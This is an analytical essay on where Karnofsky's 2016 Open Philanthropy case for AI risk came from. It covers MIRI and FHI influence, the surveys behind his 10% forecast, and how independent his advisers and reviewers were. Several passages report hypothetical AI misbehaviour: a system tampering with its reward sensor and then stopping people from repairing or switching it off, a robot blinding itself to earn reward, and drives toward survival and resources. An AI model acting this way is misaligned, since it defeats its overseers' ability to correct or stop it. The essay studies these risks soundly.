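### The same argument in the language of machine learning

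Karnofsky's May 2016 argument no longer included the decisive advantage, the pi calculator or the chimpanzees. He wrote that as goal-pursuing systems become more capable, they will pursue their goals in ways that are more effective but also more unexpected and harder to understand. A system could cause harm because a programmer formally specified something other than what they intended, or because the system failed to notice that its circumstances had changed. People might not catch the problem in time, since harmful behavior can look much like clever behavior and might only appear outside the laboratory. Institutions racing to deploy their systems might also skip precautions. Karnofsky mentioned Bostrom's book only as an example of existing work on strategy, and did not mention Yudkowsky.

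But two of Bostrom's claims are still recognizable. Karnofsky uses the difference between the intended goal and the specified one in place of the orthogonality thesis, which gives a more ordinary explanation of how a system ends up with the wrong goal. Instrumental convergence is part of his main example, a system that tampers with the sensor measuring its reward and then keeps people from repairing it or switching it off, because its reward would otherwise stop.

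Karnofsky used this example to illustrate the risk, but in 2015 GiveWell had listed such tampering among its reasons for doubt, because an AI might just set its own reward to the maximum and be no threat to the world. Tampering becomes dangerous only if the AI also protects the sensor or gathers resources to keep the reward coming. Bostrom had already described this in a passage that GiveWell quoted in a footnote, where an AI that has taken control of its own reward, which he calls wireheading, goes on to turn much of the universe into infrastructure. So Karnofsky's most technical example still depended on Bostrom's reasoning about survival.

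Karnofsky's argument kept little of the idea of a decisive advantage. He imagined a highly intelligent and "unchecked" system, or set of systems, that might put powerful technologies to bad use. His argument no longer required one machine to get far ahead of everyone else, which makes it easier to believe. But he also said less about why nobody would check such a system, and the argument needed that step to get from an accident to a catastrophe.

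### The technical problems

The new wording came from people who worked on machine learning. In 2015 GiveWell had listed five areas for research: teaching algorithms values instead of writing them in by hand, making systems better at detecting when they might be wrong, making their decisions easier to understand, helping them handle changed conditions, and improving their user interfaces. According to a footnote, the idea of teaching values came mainly from an essay by Steinhardt and the idea of detecting possible errors from conversations with Amodei, while both contributed to the other three. GiveWell treated MIRI's research agenda separately, as more a matter of mathematics, formal logic and philosophy.

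Steinhardt's *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* (2015) began with problems that can occur without superintelligence. For example, a program that identified names in text with 92% accuracy on one dataset was only 58% accurate on a similar-looking one. He thought almost no machine learning researchers would dispute that such problems exist, but that the field did too little about them.

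Steinhardt also had his own argument for why machines might end up with bad goals. A machine with false beliefs makes wrong predictions and can correct itself, but one with the wrong values may never get such a signal, because nothing in the world has to contradict them. Learning values from people is also unreliable, since people often act against their own values. Steinhardt rejected the strongest form of the orthogonality thesis but reached much the same conclusion, so the claim about goals had some support besides Bostrom's.

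But Steinhardt knew the older arguments well. He cited Bostrom on paperclips and Yudkowsky on how an AI might gain power from small beginnings, and he thanked Luke Muehlhauser and Nate Soares of MIRI, as well as Beckstead and Karnofsky, for comments on a draft. He traced some of these ideas further back, to I. J. Good's 1965 argument that machine intelligence could improve rapidly and to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's 2008 work on the drives toward survival and resources. Ideas often reached Karnofsky through MIRI and FHI, even when they had originated elsewhere.

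One method Steinhardt recommended for teaching values, inverse reinforcement learning, was developed independently of both institutes. It works out what someone wants from what they do. Steinhardt cited a paper on it by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell from 2000, the year MIRI was founded. Ng helped develop the method but evidently did not share the worry about AI risk. He later compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars, a remark Karnofsky quoted in 2016.

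In June 2016 the four advisers and two other researchers published a fuller list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways an office cleaning robot might go wrong. It might knock over a vase because nobody told it not to, or shut off its vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might throw away a phone along with the candy wrappers because nobody has time to check every item. It might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out new ways to mop. Or it might clean the office with harsh methods it learned on a factory floor. Karnofsky soon added a link to the paper to his May post.

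Amodei and colleagues found a sizable machine learning literature on how AI systems can explore safely and how they can handle conditions unlike those in their training. They found less on harmful side effects and reward gaming, which are problems of having the wrong objective, and the work on reward gaming was mostly theoretical. They credited MIRI with studying wireheading, and FHI with studying how AI might learn people's preferences. The two institutes had therefore worked on the problems closest to Bostrom's argument, while machine learning researchers had concentrated on the others.

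The paper makes a good case for premise 5, that people could do useful work now, but it adds little to the case for a catastrophe. It describes extreme scenarios as unnecessary and likely to make the discussion too speculative. Olah's post announcing the paper on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, likewise aimed to ground the concerns in real machine learning research. He and his colleagues wrote that the risk of larger accidents was harder to gauge than the risk of small ones. The example of a robot that closes its eyes shows how an objective can fail, but the case for a catastrophe also needs an explanation of why such a failure would threaten the world.

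### Was Stuart Russell's concern separate?

The accident premise would have a second source if Russell had reached the same worry without MIRI or FHI. The best early record of his views is GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), which summarizes what he told Steinhardt and the analyst Alexander Berger. The conversation took place before *Superintelligence* was published, so he was not reacting to the book.

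Russell said that nobody knew how to write down a goal for a machine without risking unacceptable decisions. Training the machine with rewards would not avoid the difficulty, because someone has to define when it gets the reward. The summary adds that Bostrom's paperclip argument applies to both approaches, and Russell suggested talking to Bostrom. Russell was also on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Jaan Tallinn, the MIRI donor, had co-founded. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem* pointed out that Russell's 2009 textbook mentions Yudkowsky and Omohundro by name.

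But he had been interested in the question since before MIRI existed. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture," and came away thinking that most of his colleagues did not care about the long-term effects of major advances in AI. He may not have reached the same answer by then.

Later in 2014, in an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Russell explained the problem in terms of optimization, with reasoning that any engineer can check without reading Bostrom. Suppose a system controls *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extremes, and if people care about one of those variables, the result may be terrible. For example, if a delivery company asks a program to minimize travel time and says nothing about fuel, the program will burn any amount of fuel to save a second.

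Russell's other main point, quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, was that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep existing and acquire resources. He was repeating an argument from Omohundro and Bostrom, both of whom he named.

Russell was therefore a partly separate source. His interest in the question and his way of explaining bad objectives seem to be his own, but he had the argument about survival and resources in common with the people Karnofsky was reading. His agreement with that argument is useful as an expert's assessment, but it does not count as an independent discovery.

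### Where the misuse argument came from

GiveWell wrote in 2015 that misuse had not been a major focus for MIRI or FHI, though it might matter as much as loss of control. According to a footnote, GiveWell based that paragraph on a conversation with Amodei, who reviewed and approved the text. He was also the source for the claim that governments could use machine learning to analyze large amounts of surveillance data.

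Amodei also suggested a less obvious danger, that advanced AI might manage a country's military strategy rather than control individual weapons. If one country expected another to build such a system, it might no longer trust nuclear deterrence. Amodei thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of AI, and one of the hardest to address.

The material on cyberattacks came from Steinhardt. He pointed out that more and more physical devices were connected to the internet, so a small group with capable software might, for instance, seize cars and use them as weapons. Governments would find such software harder to control than nuclear material because making it requires no rare ingredients.

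To describe what a government might do with AI, GiveWell reused the list of superhuman abilities it had taken from FHI's Bostrom. But the argument about misuse does not need his claims about an AI's goals or survival, because the people controlling the AI would give it the bad goal and protect it. Karnofsky had also worried about misuse in 2011, while he was still a critic of MIRI.

### Counting the sources

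GiveWell listed 33 sources at the end of its overview. One way to classify them is to assign a source to MIRI or FHI if either institute published it, if any of its authors had worked there, or if it records a conversation with their staff. By this rule 14 of the 33 belong to the two institutes:

- Bostrom's book, the survey he ran with Vincent Müller, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, Muehlhauser's replies to objections and MIRI's research agenda;
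- three records of conversations with MIRI staff, and Beckstead's notes of a conversation in which he learned FHI's budget;
- three web pages on which the institutes describe themselves or their year;
- two FLI research documents that Dewey co-wrote.

Another five are mainly about the institutes' ideas or come from a MIRI supporter: Karnofsky's 2012 critique, his conversations with Tallinn, the online discussion of *Superintelligence* and two blog posts summarizing the book. The last 14 come from elsewhere. Nine are documents from FLI, the Cambridge centre and a Stanford project, and the others are Steinhardt's essay, data on chess programs and notes from conversations with three professors.

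The share is 42% without the middle group and 58% with it, but neither figure measures how much Karnofsky relied on MIRI and FHI. GiveWell used four of the institutes' 14 sources only for a mission statement or a budget. Yudkowsky's paper counts only once, although both arguments about human evolution draw on it. The 2013 conversation counts as a MIRI source, although Amodei and Steinhardt spent much of it criticizing MIRI's approach.

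GiveWell's use of outside sources varied just as much. It quoted Steinhardt's essay in five footnotes, about as many as it gave Bostrom's book. It listed GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) and Coefficient Giving's *Tom Mitchell, School of Computer Science, Machine Learning Department, Carnegie Mellon University* (2014) but cited neither for a particular claim. Amodei's advice on misuse shaped a whole section but is not listed because he gave it in private conversations.

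### What is left without MIRI and FHI

Karnofsky might never have looked into AI risk without MIRI and FHI. But an argument can be sound no matter how someone came across it, so a useful question is what remains of the case without everything they supplied.

Without MIRI and FHI, the estimate of how soon transformative AI might arrive would lack a survey on which Karnofsky put little weight. The misuse premise would lack only Bostrom's list of abilities. The field would still be neglected, with even fewer people working on it.

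The accident premise loses much more. Machine learning researchers can still explain why a system might pursue the wrong objective, fail in new conditions and be hard to understand. Amodei and colleagues imagined one that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region needs electricity. That would be a serious accident, but engineers would presumably shut the system down and repair the grid. One could still argue for a global catastrophe without Bostrom's argument by citing Steinhardt's worry that people will gradually hand over even the functions of government to systems they don't understand, until they can no longer intervene. This wouldn't require a machine to seize power. Steinhardt thought each of his scenarios was unlikely on its own, but not implausible.

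How much this matters depends on the relative size of accident and misuse risk, which GiveWell left as a question for further research. Karnofsky did not publish a probability for either in 2016. Suppose, for illustration, that transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and that if it arrives, there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe from an accident and another 5% from misuse. The total risk is then 1%. If the accident figure drops to 1% without Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments, the total is 0.6%, which leaves most of the case intact. But if the misuse figure was only 0.5% from the start, the same drop in accident risk lowers the total from 0.55% to 0.15%, which removes nearly three quarters of the case.

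Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, but his argument did not need a high probability because the stakes were so great. Such an argument can still hold if the probability is much lower, as long as the lower figure is not just a guess. Poor reasons for expecting a catastrophe, rather than a damaging failure, would weaken it more. Karnofsky considered the importance of accident risk one of the most debatable parts of his case. Ben Garfinkel, an FHI researcher who supports work on AI safety, went further in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, saying that these arguments had received too little scrutiny for the amount of money and the number of careers they had influenced.

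Accident risk also supported the premise that people could do useful work now. The technical problems were Karnofsky's best answer to his doubts about tractability. On misuse, he had only a preliminary feeling that research would help, and he worried that paying people to talk about it would encourage premature regulation. Without a catastrophic accident to prevent, research on reliable machine learning would still be useful, but companies would have their own reasons to fund much of it. There would still be a reasonable case for studying misuse and for some technical research. That case might have made AI one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but probably not its largest bet of the year.

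## Where the estimate of a 10% chance in 20 years came from

On May 6, 2016, Karnofsky published two probabilities to support his premise that transformative AI might come soon. He believed that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was at least 10%. He considered this view moderately robust, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more. He was highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. Both numbers are minimums, so they are compatible with a much higher estimate, such as 40%.

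Without this view, Karnofsky wrote, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but Open Philanthropy would not have ranked it so high. If the chance of transformative AI within 20 years were 1% instead of 10%, the danger in that period would be a tenth as large. Karnofsky had also compared AI with other developments that might transform the world, such as very cheap clean energy or the ability to modify the human body and brain. He thought few of them were much more likely than transformative AI in the next 20 years, with pandemics as the main exception. If transformative AI had seemed a tenth as likely, it would have stood out much less from these other developments.

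He acknowledged that there was no solid basis for estimating the chance. He drew on a survey of AI researchers, some extrapolations of computing power, the recent successes of deep learning and many private conversations. He described the survey first because he thought readers would expect it to be the most useful, but he gave much more weight to the technical arguments and the conversations.

### The survey of highly cited researchers

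*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a questionnaire that two philosophers at FHI sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013. Karnofsky relied on one of the four groups surveyed, TOP100, which consisted of the 100 living authors whom Microsoft's academic search engine ranked as the most cited in AI. Twenty-nine of them replied.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence," a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that it would exist, assuming that science continued without a major disruption. The TOP100 group answered as follows:

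| Probability | Median year | Mean year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 |
| 90% | 2070 | 2168 |

Both 10% dates fall within Karnofsky's 20-year period, and he thought high-level machine intelligence was mostly harder to achieve than transformative AI. On its face, the survey therefore supports his estimate.

But 71 of the TOP100 researchers did not reply, and people who find the idea confused may be less likely to answer. Müller and Bostrom had invited the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, as part of another group, and he told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. They pressed 17 of the TOP100 researchers who had not replied for an answer. Two responded, and both expected the machines earlier than the group's averages. Müller and Bostrom conceded that two responses were too few to draw conclusions from.

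The survey's averages also exclude everyone who answered "never". This hardly affects the 10% dates, since only two of the 170 respondents in all four groups chose "never" there. But 28 of them, or 16.5%, chose it for the 90% date. Karnofsky cited the 90% dates to argue that transformative AI was very likely within 200 years and that his forecast should not face an extreme burden of proof. The survey supports that argument less well than the averages suggest.

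Karnofsky mainly objected that the respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. He worried that enthusiasts were more likely to take part, which would make the forecast dates too early. He also worried that respondents were extrapolating from past progress and overlooking how fast money and people were entering the field, which would make the dates too late. He concluded that these problems seriously undermined the survey.

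### An FHI survey and FHI's opinion

Evidence can depend on MIRI or FHI because one of them gathered it, or because it consists of their own opinions. The answers to FHI's survey were the researchers' own, but FHI could skew the result by choosing whom to ask and how to word the questions. It even told the researchers in the invitation that Bostrom would use their answers in *Superintelligence*. However, the TOP100 group came from a citation ranking, and Müller and Bostrom assumed that most of its members did not know them.

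The answers also differed from what people at FHI believed. Bostrom thought the survey's medians put too little probability on late dates. In 2017, after several more years of progress, Toby Ord and seven of his FHI colleagues, not including Bostrom, each estimated when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Ord recalled in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) that five of their eight median dates were 2034 or earlier. The TOP100 median was 2050. Müller and Bostrom had also polled people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence that they had organized or hosted. On average, these attendees gave a 24% probability that the long-run effect of such machines would be an existential catastrophe, while the TOP100 group gave 8%.

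Oren Etzioni, a critic of Bostrom who led the Allen Institute for AI, had the field's main American society ask 193 of its fellows when "we will achieve Superintelligence." According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni presented this as a refutation. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell (2016) replied that his survey was entirely consistent with the TOP100 survey, since more than half of the TOP100 respondents had also expected it to take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of human-level machines.

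They were right about the dates, because Etzioni's respondents could pick only one answer. A researcher who saw a 10% chance within 20 years would still have chosen "more than 25 years," as Russell did, so the survey cannot test Karnofsky's estimate. But a quarter of Etzioni's respondents chose "never," while only 4% of Müller and Bostrom's did when asked when they would put the chance at 50%. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than matching a typical worker, and this may explain some of the gap. Etzioni is also a skeptic, so his survey may have drawn more skeptics.

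### Computing power and failed forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, who had left MIRI for Open Philanthropy, reviewed the forecasting evidence for Karnofsky. Muehlhauser considered TOP100 the only survey whose participants were mostly AI scientists, were not mainly enthusiasts, and were chosen by an objective rule. He did no literature search because he had followed this small field since 2011. He relied heavily on the website AI Impacts, where Christiano, one of the technical advisers, and Katja Grace did much of the work.

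The usual way to extrapolate is to estimate how much computation the human brain does and work out when a computer that powerful will be affordable. By one method it already was, at about $3 an hour. By another, machines would compete with a person earning $100 an hour at some point between 2027 and 2055. Muehlhauser gave these results very little weight. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude, and most AI scientists he had talked to expected software to be the obstacle. (Computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for years, he pointed out, and nobody could build a robot that lived like a honeybee.)

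The extrapolations agreed fairly well with the surveys, but Muehlhauser did not treat them as independent evidence. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had published well-known extrapolations, and the experts surveyed may have had them in mind. Muehlhauser also suspected that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because a shorter time feels too soon and a longer one feels overconfident. In the forecasts that Grace had collected, the predicted date seemed to get later by about a year every year.

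Muehlhauser concluded that very little was known. His own 70% interval for high-level machine intelligence was roughly 10 to 120 years. That is compatible with a 10% chance by 2036, but also with 5% or 30%.

Karnofsky then considered whether past forecasts were a reason to distrust new ones. In *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?*, Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI had peaked between 1956 and 1973. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years. After that, researchers became more careful, and the boom of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. Karnofsky concluded that there had been one clear false alarm, not a long series. He admitted that he and his colleagues might well have believed the hype at the time.

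Muehlhauser thought he might have been more skeptical. He expected little from Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI but was impressed by how much Dreyfus had got right. AI researchers had hardly responded to it, and they often misrepresented it when they did. This complicates the lesson Karnofsky drew from the experts' silence about MIRI, because experts had also ignored Dreyfus, an outsider whose argument was a reason to expect slower progress.

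Muehlhauser also examined 65 individual forecasts that MIRI's contractors had collected. About 70% came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists that included Yudkowsky, and a single series of interviews, most of which appeared on LessWrong. Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, wrote that people with other social networks might have found a fairly different set, and he warned against drawing strong conclusions from this one. MIRI's influence is easier to see here than FHI's was in the survey, because the forecasts depend on MIRI for their selection and partly for the opinions they express.

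### Deep learning and the core open problems

Karnofsky gave more weight to what machines had recently learned to do. In the main image recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained person. On a standard test of transcribing speech, the error rate fell from about 24% in 2011 to about 8% in 2015. One system had learned to play many Atari games without separate adjustments for each, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four of five games.

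Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, compiled this list, but the results were public and came from laboratories with no stake in his views. He could influence only which results to include, and he chose those that the technical advisers thought had impressed academic researchers. The list included only successes, so it showed that deep learning worked on several very different problems but not how many others it had failed on.

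Karnofsky's interpretation of these results depended on the unsettled question of whether every human skill needs its own algorithm. If so, progress on images and Go is weak evidence about AI's ability to do science, but if a few general methods are enough, progress might soon spread to almost everything. He thought most earlier progress had come from specialized algorithms, but deep learning was a fairly simple method that worked in many areas. He saw a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs of the same size would be enough for transformative AI.

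His advisers tried to make this more concrete. Over several months, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt had been listing the "core open problems" of AI, meaning important kinds of reasoning that people can do but nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. Open Philanthropy invited three other early-career researchers to a meeting at its offices, and the six kept working on the list together and discussed what research might solve each problem.

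Karnofsky reported that the list did not look especially long and that many of the problems might have overlapping solutions. No item clearly required many major breakthroughs or decades of trial and error. Some, such as learning from unlabeled data, might prove very hard and slow the field down. Together, the six researchers' own estimates pointed to a chance of 10% or more within 20 years, the number Karnofsky adopted.

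The six found no clear obstacle, but that is evidence only to the extent that they would have noticed one. Karnofsky conceded there might be many core problems they hadn't thought of. A field often discovers its hardest problems only after solving the easier ones, as AI did in the 1970s. Still, a list drawn up by people who build such systems is a better basis for a forecast than a year entered in an online survey.

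The central input therefore depended on the judgment of six people, three of them Karnofsky's friends, rather than on either institute's data. He had not published the list and thought that doing so would not help most readers much, because they could not tell whether the problems were well chosen or how soon anyone might solve them. To reach his view of the list, readers would have to become experts or "form their own high-trust relationships with technical advisors." He had discussed his conclusions confidentially with many other AI researchers and saw few signs that they found them clearly unreasonable. But a researcher could doubt a forecast as modest as "at least 10%" without calling it unreasonable.

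### What would have lowered the estimate

Karnofsky insisted that he had not picked a number simply because he couldn't rule it out. He said he would have chosen a lower one if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower estimates. He also said he would have thought quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later, or if computers with the estimated power of a human brain had clearly been several decades away.

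These conditions show that the investigation could have contradicted his view. But outsiders could check only the surveys and the hardware trends, to which he gave little weight. He would have received the results that mattered most to him privately, from the same small group, so readers had to trust that he would have reported a disappointing answer.

To show that he could tell 10% from a smaller number, he gave two other developments a 5% or lower chance of happening in the next 20 years: meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat, and a highly effective drug against many kinds of cancer reaching the market. He thought transformative AI might have looked about as likely as these without the investigation. The comparison makes his estimate more meaningful but doesn't show that the estimate was accurate.

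### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Half of the 20 years have passed, and nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution has happened. But the idea that a few general methods might be enough has held up very well. Language models built on deep learning now write software, prove new theorems and do many other kinds of expert work, without a separate algorithm for each. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026), AI went from worse than a child to expert level in many domains within a few years.

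Whether this already comes close to transformative AI depends on the definition. A system meets Karnofsky's longer definition if it can do most of the world's jobs at about the cost of employing people, even if few employers have adopted it. But much of that work is physical, and current systems can't do most of it. His short definition requires the transition itself to happen, which could take years longer because businesses adopt new tools slowly. Matthew Barnett, commenting under Yudkowsky's post, used an even stricter standard from a later Open Philanthropy report, that AI must be able to raise world economic growth to 20% or 30% a year. His median date for that was around 2045.

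Karnofsky has since raised his forecast a great deal. On his blog Cold Takes in 2021, he still gave a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. In December 2025, in a reply on the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's post, he put it above 50% by 2036, and even by about 2031. Yudkowsky thinks the old number was too low. He compared conceding a 10% chance by 2036 to standing on a sinking ship in an expensive suit and announcing that it might take on enough water to sink within the week. Karnofsky answered that a chance of 10% to 50% had been plenty to justify urgent action, and that it was a bold bet compared with what most people assumed at the time.

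Nobody can score the forecast until 2036, and even then a single outcome will be limited evidence of how good it was. If transformative AI arrives by then, the outcome will favor a 10% forecast over a 1% forecast by ten to one, and a 50% forecast over Karnofsky's 10% by five to one. If it doesn't arrive, the outcome will only slightly favor the 1% forecast over his, because the two forecasts gave that outcome probabilities of 99% and 90%. People may also disagree about whether it has arrived. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019) found that many past forecasts made ten or more years ahead were too vague to judge.

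Today, however, an estimate below 10% would be hard to defend. Karnofsky's claim that a thorough investigation would support at least 10% looks right, and his advisers deserve credit for seeing how far deep learning might go. The past ten years have strengthened this premise more clearly than the other four in his case.

That success in predicting timing is not evidence for the premise that AI could cause a catastrophe by accident. The argument for accident risk also never depended on an early date. As Dafoe and Russell pointed out, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that it was no part of his argument that a big breakthrough was near. Early arrival increases the total risk over a given period and leaves less time for precautions, but only if such systems are dangerous.

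People who have followed the subject closely separate the question of when transformative AI will arrive from the question of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. One commenter on the LessWrong post, who had worked at a research center that Open Philanthropy funded, thought that acting on the possibility of AI within two decades looked like a great decision in hindsight. He still considered the risk of ruin fairly low, as he had for a long time, because he thought there had been little evidence about it. Karnofsky now expects transformative AI much sooner than he used to, but he wrote in the same discussion that the top of his range for the probability of an AI catastrophe has fallen to perhaps 50%.

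## How independent the advisers, outside researchers and reviewers were

From 2014 to 2016, Karnofsky's team at Open Philanthropy checked MIRI's and FHI's claims about the danger of AI by hiring people to study it, questioning technical advisers at length, talking to AI researchers outside its own circle and commissioning reviews of MIRI's papers. How much these checks add depends on who the people were, how the team found them and how freely they could disagree.

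### Staff and advisers

Dewey, Beckstead and Muehlhauser, who did much of the staff work on AI risk, had all worked at MIRI, FHI or both. The four technical advisers had looser ties to the institutes, but three were friends of Karnofsky.

| Person | Role in 2016 | Tie to MIRI or FHI | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Dewey | Program officer for AI risk | Worked at FHI; research associate at MIRI | Worked at the Future of Life Institute |
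| Nick Beckstead | Program officer for scientific research; led the MIRI grant investigation | Worked at FHI | Karnofsky's housemate |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Reviewed the evidence on forecasting | Ran MIRI | |
| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser | Did research with MIRI | |
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser | Criticized MIRI's strategy to its face in 2013 | Close friend of Karnofsky |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Technical adviser | Criticized MIRI's strategy in 2013; MIRI staff commented on his 2015 essay | Close friend of Karnofsky |
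| Chris Olah | Technical adviser | None reported | Close friend of Karnofsky |

Muehlhauser, Dewey and Beckstead had all chosen to work on these questions before they joined Open Philanthropy, so their concern about AI is weak evidence that the investigation turned up anything new. Still, a former employee may know an institute's weaknesses better than anyone. Muehlhauser had conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI in 2012, and he later warned readers not to draw strong conclusions from forecasts that MIRI had collected.

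Karnofsky regarded such connections as an advantage. He thought a funder could easily do harm, for instance by encouraging exaggerated news coverage, which might lead to bad regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. He thought the best protection was to know both the leading researchers and the people most worried about the risk. That was a good reason to have Dewey make grants, but he could not give an independent second opinion on Bostrom.

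Christiano had worked with MIRI more directly. In the 2013 transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Muehlhauser says Christiano is developing a result on probability and mathematics that came out of a MIRI workshop the year before. Christiano later wrote a paper with two MIRI researchers. He also had his own approach to making AI safe, which he described in a series of blog posts.

Karnofsky had met Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were early in their careers, that they were not a representative sample of AI researchers, and that it was risky to rely on them too heavily. But he considered all three to be at the cutting edge of the field, and he could listen to their discussions for as long as he liked. Few eminent professors would have given him that much time. However, a researcher who thought AI risk was a silly subject would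 have been unlikely to end up in this group.

The advisers were willing to criticize MIRI. Karnofsky opened the 2013 meeting by telling Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often talked about how bad MIRI's strategy was. Steinhardt then argued with Yudkowsky about whether statistical tests could show that an AI would behave well. Yudkowsky did not think such tests could provide even 90% confidence in a superintelligence, because it would operate under conditions very different from the test conditions. Steinhardt was more hopeful and objected to relying entirely on formal proofs.

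Karnofsky and his friends did disagree with MIRI's strategy, but they had been forming their criticisms in conversation with one another. Their three opinions were therefore not independent, either about the strategy or about the danger from AI.

### Talking to researchers outside the circle

During its first investigation in 2014, the team interviewed three computer science professors, Stuart Russell, Tom Dietterich and Tom Mitchell. Russell was only partly independent, and the team didn't cite the other two interviews for any particular claim, so it is hard to tell whether those two interviews changed anyone's mind. In the longer account that Open Philanthropy posted in 2016, Karnofsky recalled only that the team had talked to "a few AI researchers." Three interviews might be enough to uncover a strong objection that is well known in the field, but they are far too few to establish what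 the field thinks.

The team made a more serious attempt in the spring of 2016. It approached AI and machine learning researchers it had no strong relationship with, and made a particular effort to find skeptics. By the time of his May post, Karnofsky had requested 35 conversations and held 25. About three quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest were with students and junior researchers at leading institutions.

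Karnofsky and his colleagues met fewer strong skeptics than they had expected. They spoke to a couple of highly skeptical researchers, but a few prominent researchers they suspected of being highly skeptical declined to talk. Most of the people they did reach had apparently not spent much time on the question. Insofar as these researchers had views, most seemed to support Karnofsky's general views and goals, though he stressed that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written. The conversations made him slightly more positive about the cause.

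The refusals matter because the sample is small. If "a couple" means two, 8% of the 25 researchers were highly skeptical. If three of the ten researchers whose conversations had not happened were also highly skeptical, the share of all 35 rises to 14%, and if all ten were, it rises to 34%. Some of the ten may just have been busy. Even at 34%, most of the researchers would not be highly skeptical, but the 35 were not a random sample. Karnofsky noted that he could usually reach the researchers he wanted through a couple of mutual acquaintances.

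He had also taken a position that was easy to support. He expected AI to do more good than harm, thought government regulation would probably be unhelpful at that point, and wanted leading AI researchers to lead the technical work on safety, some of which he planned to fund. A researcher could welcome all this while thinking a global catastrophe very unlikely, and might prefer not to argue with a possible funder. The conversations were confidential, often short, and partly meant to keep communication with the field open.

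Researchers who have barely thought about a danger are likely to react in much the same way whether or not it is real, so their general support is weak evidence for Karnofsky's premises. The conversations were a better test of whether his case contained an error obvious to any specialist, and most of the 25 apparently found none. The conversations also supported his earlier impression that the field had largely ignored the subject. They seem to justify a slight increase in confidence.

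### The review of MIRI's research

In 2016 Open Philanthropy also arranged a formal review of MIRI's technical work. MIRI sent five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. All belonged to its "Agent Foundations" agenda, an attempt to work out mathematically how a reliable AI system should reason.

Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that someone could in principle calculate. One outside reviewer explained it with the digits of pi. Nobody knows the digit in decimal place 10<sup>100</sup>. In standard probability theory, the probability that it is 7 must be either 0 or 1, because the definition of pi already determines the digit. A sensible person would say about 1/10, and would want the probabilities of all ten digits to add up to 1. MIRI was looking for a general method for producing such answers.

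The remaining paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, concerned programs that reason about themselves. A program might install a new version of itself only after proving that the new version is safe. The new version will also rely on proofs, so the old one has to establish that those proofs are reliable. This is hard because, as Kurt Gödel showed, a sufficiently rich logical system cannot prove its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that supports a limited chain of approvals, in which a program able to check *n* generations of successors can approve one able to check *n* − 1. Each additional level requires a stronger mathematical assumption.

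According to Open Philanthropy, two of the four technical advisers reviewed each of the four results that MIRI had written up. The outside reviewers were seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and how it might make advanced AI safer. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to discuss everything.

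Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favor work by newer staff, partly to see what another new employee might contribute and partly to limit conflicts of interest, since Christiano might have collaborated on older work. But this precaution did not cover the fifth result, a method called logical induction, which MIRI considered more impressive than its earlier work. MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential, so it presented the result to Dewey and Christiano, who wrote the only reviews. Dewey had been a MIRI research associate, and Christiano had worked with the institute.

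Open Philanthropy asked the eight outside academics to review the quality of MIRI's research and how much progress it represented. Only the advisers and Dewey judged whether that research would reduce the risk from AI. The academics' reviews are therefore a check on MIRI as a research group, but they are not evidence for or against the risk itself.

### What the reviewers thought

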